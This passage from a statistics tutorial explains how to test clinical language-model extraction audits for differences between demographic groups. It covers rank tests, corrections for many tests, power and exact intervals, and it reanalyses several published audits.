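The auditor could also code each patient as 1 or 0 and run a Kruskal-Wallis test. For yes-or-no data, H with the tie correction always equals Pearson's statistic multiplied by (N − 1)/N. Here H is 4.73 × 399/400, or 4.72, and the p-value is again 0.19. The two tests are practically the same, so reporting both does not confirm the result. The tie correction matters here because every patient has one of only two values. Without it, H would be 1.25 and the p-value 0.74.

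Pearson's test becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, as they do for missed Latino and Asian patients. Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value without Pearson's approximation. It keeps the size of each group and the total number of misses fixed, lists every way the misses could be divided among the groups, and adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. For White and Asian patients alone, Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.06 and Fisher's gives 0.08.

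### One score per variable

Auditors often calculate one F1 for each variable in each group, because that is how they report accuracy overall. It is then tempting, but wrong, to put those numbers into a Kruskal-Wallis test. Here is an invented audit of five variables:

| Variable | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Smoking | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Tumor stage | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
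| Drug dose | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Date of onset | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The rank sums are 45, 40 and 35, which give an H of 0.50 and a p-value of 0.78. Yet the model does best for White patients and worst for Asian patients on every variable. The Kruskal-Wallis test misses this pattern because it assumes that the 15 numbers are independent, but the numbers in each row are matched because they concern the same variable. The large differences between easy and hard variables obscure the small differences between groups. Kruskal and Wallis warned against using H for matched data and recommended Friedman's test.

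Friedman's test ranks the groups within each row. White patients get rank 3 five times, Black patients rank 2 and Asian patients rank 1, so the rank sums are 15, 10 and 5. With n rows and k groups, the statistic is:

Q = 12/(n × k × (k+1)) × sum(R_i²) − 3n(k+1) = 12/(5 × 3 × 4) × (15² + 10² + 5²) − 60 = 10

The chi-square approximation gives a p-value of 0.007, but the exact value is 0.0008. Three groups can come in six orders, so if order were random, the chance that the other four variables would all repeat the first one's order is (1/6)⁴.

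Friedman's test fits the layout of the table, but its sample size is the number of variables, which is five here. Adding patients makes each F1 score more precise but doesn't add observations to the test.

The rows are not fully independent either, because the same patients supply all five. If the Asian sample included, by chance, several people with confusing charts, all five Asian scores would fall together, and Friedman's test would treat the effect of one unlucky sample as five independent pieces of evidence. Drawing conclusions about patients therefore requires results for individual patients.

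*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem of ignoring matching, though it did not study extraction. The researchers had four models write discharge instructions for 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. Each model wrote instructions for every encounter four times, with only the stated race or ethnicity changed. The researchers compared tone and readability with Kruskal-Wallis tests or ANOVA, as if the four versions came from unrelated encounters. For tone in GPT-4's texts, the Kruskal-Wallis test gave H = 3.19 and p = 0.36.

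Instructions for different diagnoses probably vary in tone far more than four versions of the same instructions. Ignoring the matching leaves that variation in the comparison, which can hide a small but consistent effect of race. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the texts showed no major difference by race or ethnicity. They acknowledge that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences, but a Friedman test could have detected smaller differences in the same texts than their test could.

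### Comparing two groups

The Mann-Whitney test is the two-group version of Kruskal-Wallis. It compares each patient in one group with every patient in the other. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the patient from the first group has the higher score, with each tie counting as half. In the ten-patient example, White patients score higher than Asian patients in 11 of the 12 pairs, so U is 11.

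Dividing U by the number of pairs measures the size of the gap as the chance that a randomly chosen White patient outscores a randomly chosen Asian patient, which is 92% here. With seven patients, there are 35 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, and four are at least this lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is 4/35, or 0.11.

With three or more groups, a significant Kruskal-Wallis result does not show which groups differ. Dunn's test is the usual follow-up. It takes the difference between two groups' average ranks, using the original ranking of all patients, and divides by its standard error:

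z = (average rank of group i − average rank of group j) / √(N(N+1)/12 × (1/n_i + 1/n_j))

Auditors would not normally run Dunn's test after a Kruskal-Wallis p-value of 0.15, but doing so for the ten patients illustrates the arithmetic. For White and Asian patients, z is the difference in mean ranks divided by its standard error, (7.5 − 3.0)/2.31, or 1.95, which gives a p-value of 0.05. The three groups form three pairs, so the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests multiplies this p-value by three, giving 0.15. The formula for z also needs an adjustment when many values are tied.

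Some researchers run separate Mann-Whitney tests with a Bonferroni correction instead of Dunn's test, as *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* does to compare models. Dunn's test is more consistent with the Kruskal-Wallis test because it uses the same ranks, while separate Mann-Whitney tests rank the observations again for each pair.

### Shuffling, resampling and mixed models

A permutation test estimates the p-value without relying on the chi-square approximation, so it suits small groups and heavily tied scores. PRIMER-e, a statistical software developer, describes the procedure for Kruskal-Wallis: shuffle the scores among all the patients, recalculate H, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which H is at least as large as in the real data. *K-Sample Rank Tests and their Combinations* (Scholz and Zhu, 2023) provides an R package that calculates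 exact or simulated p-values, with or without ties.

A permutation test also works for scores that exist only for a whole group. For example, an auditor may calculate a single F1 from all the items extracted for Black patients. This leaves no per-patient scores to rank, but the auditor can still shuffle the race labels and recalculate the gap in F1. All of a patient's notes must get the same label in each shuffle, because they are not independent.

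The patient-level bootstrap estimates how large the gap might be. The auditor draws patients at random from each group, allowing repeats, until each new group is as large as the original. The auditor includes all of a patient's notes each time that patient is drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps form an approximate confidence interval.

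The bootstrap can mislead in tiny groups because it can only reuse the patients already in the sample. If a model scores perfectly on all four patients in a group, every new sample of that group will also be perfect. The interval for the group's score would run from 1.00 to 1.00, even though four patients are too few to show that the model would score perfectly on others.

A mixed model is useful when each patient contributes several notes or fields and the auditor wants to account for differences between them. For yes-or-no results, a simple version is:

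log(odds of a correct extraction) = a + b × group + c × note length + patient effect + variable effect

The patient effect accounts for differences in how hard patients' records are to extract from, and the variable effect accounts for differences in difficulty between variables. The regression can therefore use every extracted field without treating fields from one patient as independent. The group coefficient, b, measures the gap between the two groups. If b is −0.5, the odds of a correct extraction in the second group are e^(−0.5), or 0.61, times those in the first. If the language model is right 90% of the time for the first group, it would be right about 85% of the time for comparable patients and variables in the second.

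Adding note length changes the meaning of b, which then compares patients whose notes are equally long. If one group's notes are shorter and the model does worse on short notes, b could be close to zero even though the model makes more errors for that group. Auditors should report the gap both with and without such adjustments. Mixed models rely on more assumptions than the other methods, and their estimates can be unstable when a group has few patients or few errors.

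### An audit of chemotherapy side effects

The model in *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* identifies side effects of chemotherapy. A transformer language model trained on clinical text converts each patient's notes into numbers. A second network then refines these numbers using a graph that links notes to symptom terms and links terms that occur together. The model outputs four yes-or-no answers per patient, for pain, stomach and bowel problems or dehydration, anemia, and infection or a low white cell count.

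The Stanford researchers developed the model on 1,647 patients, using diagnosis codes as labels, and tested it on another 106 whose notes they labeled by hand. They calculated an F1 score for each patient and compared the scores using rank tests because these tests do not assume a normal distribution.

| Comparison | Mean F1 | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female 0.73, male 0.61 | U = 1686.5 | 0.07 |
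| Race | White 0.63, Asian 0.71, other 0.79, Black 1.00 | H = 5.5 | 0.14 |
| Ethnicity | Non-Hispanic 0.64, Hispanic 0.82, other 1.00 | H = 7.75 | 0.02 |

With four answers per patient, F1 can take only seven values, from 0 to 1. The model got all four answers right for 31% of patients, so about 33 of the 106 tied at 1.0. An analysis of scores with this many ties depends on the tie correction.

The means for the racial groups range from 0.63 to 1.00, yet the p-value is 0.14. The article does not give the size of each group in the test set, but 3.8% of the study's patients were Black, which would mean about four of the 106 in the test set. A perfect average for four people is weak evidence that the model works better for Black patients, and the test is unlikely to detect a difference involving so few people. The researchers calculated bootstrap intervals for the model's overall performance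 but not for the groups, where they would be more useful to readers.

The gap between the sexes is 12 points, with a p-value of 0.07. If about half the test patients were women, as in the whole study, there were roughly 2,800 possible pairs of one woman and one man. A U of 1686.5 then means the woman had the higher score in about 60% of these pairs, counting ties as half.

Of the three comparisons, only ethnicity has a significant result. The text attributes it to a Mann-Whitney test, but it was evidently a Kruskal-Wallis test, because there are three groups and an H of 7.75 with two degrees of freedom gives the reported p-value of 0.02. According to their methods, the researchers use Dunn's test after such a result, but they report no follow-up for ethnicity, so it is unclear which groups differ. Only 12 of the study's 1,753 patients were recorded as neither Hispanic nor non-Hispanic. The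 perfect score for "other" therefore probably comes from one or two people, and the main difference is likely to be the 18 points between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

That difference favors Hispanic patients, who made up 16% of the study. The researchers suggest that gaps between ethnic groups may come from underrepresentation in the training data or from differences in how clinicians write notes. Underrepresentation, however, would normally lead to worse results for Hispanic patients. Their higher F1 also doesn't seem to come from having many more kinds of side effect. By diagnosis code, they averaged 1.99 of the four categories, and non-Hispanic patients averaged 1.91.

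The gap could also be a false positive, since the researchers ran nine such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. Another comparison, by number of diagnosis categories, had a p-value of 0.04, but Dunn's test then found no significant difference between any two groups. This can happen because the Kruskal-Wallis test combines the evidence from all the groups, while each follow-up comparison uses only part of it and has to meet a stricter threshold.

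The reference standard is also in doubt. All four annotators labeled the same notes for only six patients, and a single annotator labeled the notes for each of the other 100. Agreement was 1.0 for infection and low white cell counts but 0.26 for anemia, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Six patients are too few to show whether agreement varied by race or sex.

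### An audit of depression severity

In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could rate how ill a patient was, from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Three psychiatrists independently rated 77 notes from Johns Hopkins, and the researchers compared the model's ratings with the psychiatrists' average.

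They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model's kappa was 0.85 overall, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 between pairs of psychiatrists. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because an average of three ratings is more reliable than a single psychiatrist's rating.

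Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of notes, so there was no score per patient for a Kruskal-Wallis test to rank. The researchers used a permutation test instead. For each comparison, they randomly split the notes 5,000 times into sets the same sizes as the real groups and counted how often the difference in kappa was at least as large as the observed one.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa | p |
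|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female 0.88, male 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Race | Non-White 0.83, White 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Note length | Under 1,007 words 0.72, longer notes 0.92 | 0.003 |

The test suits the data well, though the researchers shuffled notes rather than patients. They allowed up to two notes from the same inpatient stay, so some notes may not be independent. But the 77 notes were drawn at random from a pool of 499, so there are probably few such pairs.

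The comparison by race is the least informative of the three. It merges Black, Asian and other patients into one group with only 27 notes, and the article gives no confidence interval for the difference. Note length had a much clearer effect, with a difference as large as the one observed appearing in only about 15 of the 5,000 random splits. Li and colleagues suggest that short notes give the model too little information and that a person may need to review them. The model would then make more errors for a group whose notes tend to be short.

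Part of the effect could come from kappa itself, because ratings that are off by one point lower kappa more when patients in a group are all about equally ill than when they range from mild to severe. Short notes might describe patients with a narrower range of severity. Comparing the average error in points would help separate the two explanations.

Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of errors. A model that rated men one point too high and women one point too low could have the same kappa for both, while making men look two points sicker than equally ill women. Li and colleagues checked for this separately. GPT-4o rated 22 notes too high and nine too low, and neither sex nor race significantly predicted either kind of error. They advise caution because there were so few errors.

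## Correcting for many tests with the false discovery rate

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when two groups do not differ. That is tolerable for one test, but audits usually run many. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* used three sizes of Llama model to find 13 symptoms in clinical notes, and compared performance by race and gender. Testing every symptom in every model for both attributes would take 13 × 3 × 2 = 78 tests. If there were no real gaps, about four tests (78 × 0.05 = 3.9) would still be significant on average, and if the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^78, or about 98%. The researchers call their group comparisons exploratory because the groups were small.

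The number of tests grows quickly as scores and groups are added. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (Jones, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested three models that assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. It reports six scores per model for each of 15 groups defined by sex, age, race and insurance, or 270 results in total. Comparing every pair of groups within each attribute would take 432 tests, and if there were no real gaps, about 22 of them would be expected to give false alarms.

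With that many results, an auditor can find support for opposite conclusions. One of the models, GatorTron, had higher precision for White patients than for Asian patients (66% versus 59%) but lower accuracy (10% versus 17%). Accuracy here appears to mean the share of summaries with every code right, which was easier to achieve for Asian patients because they had fewer codes each.

Testing many comparisons can produce false alarms even when auditors don't use p-values. *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models* compared F1 between four racial groups for eight substances, using the 80% rule instead of a significance test. It included a group if at least five of its patients used the substance. Suppose a model's true recall is 0.90 for every group, and the smallest group has five patients who used each substance. The model will miss two or more of the five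 about 8% of the time, which lowers the group's measured recall to 0.60 or less and breaks the rule. Over eight substances, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 49%.

### Bonferroni and Holm

A family of tests is the set of tests that auditors correct together. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests in the family. Equivalently, auditors can keep the threshold at 0.05 and multiply each p-value by the number of tests, capping the result at 1. Both versions limit the chance of one or more false positives in the family to 5%, however the tests are related.

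*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of language models that answer library users' questions, clearly defines its family of tests. For each setting and demographic characteristic, it ran nine comparisons (three language models, each checked with three classifiers), so the significance threshold was 0.05/9, or 0.0056.

*MedAlign* (2023) tested six models on clinicians' instructions about health records and applied a Bonferroni correction. Only two differences between groups remained significant. In one of them, a version of GPT-4 scored 87.4% for Asian patients and 57.3% for White patients. The study defines bias as any statistically significant difference between groups, so it might have found more bias with a milder correction.

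*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on Bonferroni. The auditor compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

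Developers face the same problem when they compare prompts. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) tested several prompts for finding severe diarrhea in patients' notes. No difference between prompts remained significant after Holm's correction, so the study describes its chosen prompt as the best of those tried without claiming to have shown an improvement.

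### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive, which is a demanding standard for an audit of dozens of fields. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The FDR is the expected share of false positives among all results declared significant, with the share counted as zero when no results are significant. If auditors control the FDR at 5% and report 20 gaps, they can expect about one of them to be false. This is a long-run average, so any particular audit may have more or fewer false positives.

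The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a threshold of (i/m) × 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

Suppose an audit runs a Kruskal-Wallis test for race on each of eight extracted fields, with these invented results:

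| Field | Raw p | Threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted | Holm adjusted | Bonferroni adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Pain severity | 0.011 | 0.01250 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.088 |
| Date of onset | 0.019 | 0.01875 | 0.051 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Drug dose | 0.030 | 0.02500 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| Family history | 0.12 | 0.03125 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
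| Tumor stage | 0.28 | 0.03750 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Allergies | 0.45 | 0.04375 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.05000 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1 |

Four fields are significant without correction. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps two, smoking and pain severity, while Holm and Bonferroni keep only smoking.

Date of onset has a p-value of 0.019, just above its threshold of 0.01875. It would still have been significant if the p-value for drug dose had been 0.024. Drug dose would then have met its own threshold of 0.025, and step 4 would have made date of onset significant too.

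The Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p-value is the raw p-value multiplied by m/i. For pain severity, that is 0.011 × 8/2 = 0.044. If a result further down the table has a lower adjusted value, the auditor uses that lower value instead. The auditor can then compare every adjusted value with 0.05. Some researchers call these adjusted values q-values. *Large Language Models for Optimizing Patient Recruitment Decisions in Voice Data Generation* uses that term after applying the procedure to 49 tests.

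The auditor would follow up smoking and pain severity with Dunn's test. Starting with Kruskal-Wallis keeps the family of tests to eight, one per field. Four racial groups form six pairs, so testing every pair in every field from the start would have taken 48 tests.

### Tests that share patients

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but the tests in an audit are rarely independent because the same patients supply the data for every field. Sharing patients does not change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them occur in clusters, so many audits have none and a few have several.

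In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (2001), Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others more likely. Tests on fields from the same patients plausibly behave this way, though the proof does not cover every test an auditor might use.

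They also gave a version that is valid under any dependence between the tests. It multiplies the adjusted p-values by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.72 for eight tests. This raises the adjusted value for smoking from 0.032 to 0.087, and no field remains significant. Holm's method is also valid under any dependence, and smoking remains significant with it, so it is the better choice here for an auditor worried about dependence.

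Another option is to extend the permutation test. The auditor shuffles the race labels among patients while keeping each patient's fields together, reruns all eight tests and records the smallest p-value. After several thousand shuffles, the adjusted p-value for smoking is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.004 or lower. Keeping each patient's fields together preserves the dependence between them.

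Correcting for many tests can't fix p-values that were calculated wrongly. The vagus nerve study compared model sizes using t-tests on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. If those tests treated each resample as an observation, as the description suggests, a difference one tenth the size of its standard error would have a p-value of about 0.002 instead of the correct 0.92. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the wrong p-value would be 0.03, which would still look significant.

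### The chemotherapy audit recalculated

No research group seems to have published an audit of language-model extraction that runs Kruskal-Wallis tests across sex and race and then controls the FDR. The nearest match is *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes*, whose researchers ran rank tests but did not correct them. They published all nine p-values, so anyone can do the second half:

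| Comparison | Raw p | Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Number of diagnosis categories | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Sex | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Insurance | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Cancer stage | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Emergency visit or hospital stay | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Cancer type | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Number of notes | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Neither of the two significant results remains significant after correction. Taken alone, ethnicity would have an adjusted p-value of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, and the number of diagnosis categories also comes to 0.04 × 9/2 = 0.18. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, nine tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower about 17% of the time.

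Whether the difference between ethnic groups is significant, however, depends on which tests are in the family. Its adjusted value would be 0.06 in a family of only sex, race and ethnicity, and 0.04, which is significant, with race and ethnicity alone. An auditor could defend any of these families if they had chosen it beforehand, but choosing the smallest one now would mean choosing it for its result. The difference in F1 between ethnic groups is best treated as a tentative finding to check in new patients.

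Correction can only raise p-values, so it makes no difference when no result was significant before it. Xie, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Disparities and Algorithm Bias in Natural Language Processing of Epilepsy Outcomes*, compared a seizure extraction model's accuracy and false negative rate by race, gender, income, insurance and age, and every p-value was above 0.05. Correction also matters little when the evidence is very strong. In the same study, the extracted data showed fewer recent seizures in White patients than in others, with a p-value of 0.00001, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests.

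### Why the family must be fixed in advance

In the eight-field example, smoking and pain severity were significant after Benjamini-Hochberg. Suppose the auditors add five fields that the model extracts equally well for everyone, all with high p-values. The family now has 13 tests, and the adjusted value for smoking is 0.004 × 13 = 0.052. Neither gap is significant any longer, although the data for both fields are the same. A developer who wanted to avoid finding significant gaps could do so by testing more easy fields.

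Padding can also make doubtful gaps significant. Suppose the auditors instead add eight comparisons of short and long notes, where the model's performance obviously differs, each with a p-value of 0.001. These take the first eight ranks in a family of 16. Drug dose moves to rank 12 and its adjusted value falls to 0.030 × 16/12 = 0.04, so all four doubtful gaps between racial groups become significant. Bonferroni does not have this weakness, because its threshold depends only on the number of tests.

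Published audits differ in which tests they group into one family for correction. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) tested programs that remove names and other identifying details from clinical records. It corrected separately for each of four characteristics, using thresholds of 5% for gender, 0.83% for race, and 1.67% each for a name's popularity and the decade it came from. The threshold for race is 5% divided by six, the number of pairs that four racial groups form. Treating all 13 comparisons across the four characteristics as one family would have lowered every threshold to 0.38%. The correction also did not account for the number of programs tested, since the threshold for gender remained 5%.

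*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models that screen for psychiatric disorders, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 12 tests of how the models' written explanations related to their answers. It did not correct its comparisons by sex or race, which were descriptive, and it merged the smaller racial groups because they had few members. A paper can therefore report using Benjamini-Hochberg without having applied it to the fairness results.

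A more serious mistake is to correct only the results that were already significant. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan changed the race and gender stated in real clinical sentences and measured how the model's probability for certain words changed. Soetan reports that all 17 significant findings survived Benjamini-Hochberg, including two with a p-value of 0.050. The threshold reaches 0.05 only at the last rank, so the family must have left out every test that was not significant.

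The correction can be redone for eight of the 17 findings, which concern words that describe how patients act, such as "requested" and "declined". Soetan tested six such words and compared seven groups with White men, which makes 42 tests. When these 42 tests are corrected together, four of the eight findings remain significant, with adjusted p-values of about 0.02 or lower. These four are the lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and Black women. The findings for "declined" and "presented" are no longer significant.

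Auditors can avoid these problems by writing down the fields, groups, models and score before they see any results. A sensible family contains the tests that inform a single decision. For a hospital deciding whether to use one model, that could be every field it plans to extract, tested by sex and by race with one score. Tests the auditors think of later can go in a separate list marked exploratory.

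### Whether safety checks should correct at all

Some researchers object to any correction. The epidemiologist Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that scientists should accept some false leads to avoid missing important findings. This argument is especially strong for a safety check, because a false alarm may take a few days of rereading charts to resolve, while a missed gap could affect every patient in a group for as long as the hospital uses the model.

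Correction makes missed gaps considerably more common. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a particular gap at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction reduces that chance to about 53% for eight tests and about 27% for 78 tests. Benjamini-Hochberg usually reduces it less, especially when several fields have real gaps. Correction also puts thorough audits at a disadvantage, because an auditor who checks 50 fields needs stronger evidence about each one than an auditor who checks five. A developer auditing its own model may also welcome correction as a respectable reason to dismiss an unfavorable result.

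Correcting for many tests reduces false alarms, which can do harm beyond wasting time. A team that changes a prompt to close a gap that does not exist may make the model worse for other patients. If most alarms turn out to be false, staff will begin to ignore the real ones too. Without correction, a critic of a model could also test hundreds of combinations and publish only the worst result.

Whether to correct a p-value depends on the decision it will inform. If the third smallest of eight p-values is 0.019 before correction, that is a good enough reason to look at the field again, but weak support for a public claim that the model is biased. Auditors can serve both purposes by reporting the raw and adjusted p-values, the size of each gap, and the total number of tests. *Hurtful Words* (2020), an audit of language models trained on clinical text, similarly counts the prediction tasks with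 a significant gap before and after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and gives the share of those gaps that favor each group.

If more notes are available, a second sample can settle much of the argument. The auditors in the eight-field example could use new patients to retest the four fields whose raw p-values were below 0.05. The new family would have only four tests, so the correction would be mild. If there were no real gap between two groups, a retest comparing them would have only about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant difference in the same direction as before, even without correction.

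## When a subgroup has few patients

Correcting for many tests protects auditors against false alarms. But with small groups, they are more likely to miss a real gap, because chance strongly affects a score from 20 patients.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a stated size if that gap exists. Researchers usually plan for 80%. Suppose the model in the example audit has a true recall of 0.90 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The audit has 280 White and 20 Asian patients with the condition, so the standard error of the gap is:

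√(0.90 × 0.10/280 + 0.80 × 0.20/20) = 0.091

The true gap of 0.10 is only 1.10 times the standard error, but the observed gap has to reach about 1.96 times the standard error to be significant at the 0.05 level. Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

power = Φ(gap/standard error − 1.96) = Φ(1.10 − 1.96) = 0.19

Power is therefore about 20%. The formula is rough for groups this small, and an exact calculation for Fisher's test gives about 28%. In simulations, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also found that tests detected gaps in small groups more often than such formulas predict, though the predictions were closer from about 200 patients up. By either estimate, this audit would miss a 10-point gap at least 70% of the time.

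Adding White patients would hardly help. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 Asian patients, and even with a million White patients the formula would still give a power of about 20%. To reach 80%, the gap must be 2.80 times the standard error, which requires this many Asian patients:

0.80 × 0.20 / ((0.10/2.80)² − 0.90 × 0.10/280) = 168

The same formulas show what the audit could detect in each of its smaller groups, compared with the 280 White patients:

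| Group | Patients | Power for a 10-point gap | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70 | 50% | 15 points |
| Latino | 30 | 26% | 25 points |
| Asian | 20 | 20% | 31 points |

Low power also makes significant results tend to overstate the gap. If measured recall for White patients is 0.90, Fisher's test gives a significant result only when the model misses at least six of the 20 Asian patients, a gap of at least 20 points. An audit that detected the true 10-point gap would therefore report a gap at least twice as large.

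Recall is calculated only from patients who have the condition. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that when auditors compare recall between groups, the sample size that matters is the number of positive cases in the smaller group. An audit could include 500 Asian patients and still have very little power if only 20 of them have the condition. Roy and colleagues ran audits on synthetic data for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, including race, sex and income. The number of diseases in which a characteristic showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Whether an audit finds a significant gap therefore depends partly on how many patients with the condition are in each group.

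*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compared how well two kinds of prediction model performed in patient subgroups. It could calculate a required size for 156 subgroups, and only 57 of them had enough patients.

### Exact intervals

Suppose the model finds the condition in all 20 Asian patients who have it. The usual formula for a confidence interval uses the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when recall p is 1. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 patients are too few to rule out a lower recall. The bootstrap gives the same interval.

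An exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit here is the recall at which 20 successes out of 20 would have a probability of 2.5%:

0.025^(1/20) = 0.83

If the model finds all 20 Asian patients, the exact 95% interval is 83% to 100%, so it could still be missing one Asian patient in six. If it finds 16 of the 20, the interval is 56% to 94%.

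Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Both they and bootstrap intervals did worse in smaller samples. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both have a lower limit of 84%, so choosing between them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula.

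### When no result could be significant

Some groups are so small that a test cannot reach significance whatever the data. Suppose an audit uses a rank test to compare one Asian patient's F1 with those of 20 White patients. If no scores are tied, the Asian patient can occupy any of 21 ranks. The two most extreme are the lowest and the highest, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

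For groups of n₁ and n₂ patients, the smallest two-sided p-value of a rank test is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n₁ patients from n₁ + n₂:

| Group sizes | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 0.095 |
| 1 and 39 | 0.050 |
| 2 and 20 | 0.009 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.029 |

Tied scores can raise these minimums further, and correcting for multiple tests lowers the threshold they must meet. In a family of eight tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00625, which a comparison of 2 and 20 patients cannot meet. Including such a comparison makes the threshold stricter for the other tests, even though it cannot detect a gap itself. Auditors can work out the smallest attainable p-value from the group sizes alone, so they can exclude such tests before seeing any scores and report only the counts for those groups.

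Yes-or-no results have similar limits. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone, in which a group is too small for the test to detect discrimination, however large the disparity. For example, if a program gives 30% of all people a negative decision, a group of ten needs at least six negative decisions before the test counts it as disadvantaged.

A small group can have enough patients to show that a model does worse for them but too few to show that it does better. Suppose a model's recall is known to be 0.90 in a large population, and auditors compare a small group with that figure, allowing a 2.5% error rate in each direction. Two misses in two patients would be enough to show that recall is lower in the group, because the chance of that at 0.90 recall is 0.10² = 0.01. Showing that recall is higher would take at least 36 patients with no misses,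 because the chance of no misses in 35 patients is 0.90³⁵, which is still just above 0.025.

### Small groups in recent studies

*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* tested its three symptom-finding Llama models on 362 notes from 23 patients who had the nerve stimulator and 105 notes from six who had other surgery. The largest model had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.92 to 0.97. A smaller model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, which the paper describes as greater demographic sensitivity.

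That difference may come from about three people. In the nerve stimulation records as a whole, 4% of patients were Asian and 9% were Black, which would mean one Asian and two Black patients among the 23. The second test set had one Asian participant, two Black participants and at most three White participants. Even if the model did worse on both Black patients than on all three White patients, a rank test could not give a p-value below 0.20. The minimum is 0.50 when comparing the one Asian patient with the three White patients.

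The interval for each sex is also probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled notes rather than patients. They acknowledge that this ignores the similarity between notes about the same person. The nerve stimulation test set had about 16 notes per patient. If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, the design effect would be 5.4 and the correct intervals would be about 2.3 times as wide, or roughly 6 points either side of 0.95.

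Rare symptoms cause the same difficulty within a group of any size. Each test set had only two to four cases of self-harm, and the models' recall for it ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. If a model finds one case out of two, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 1% to 99%.

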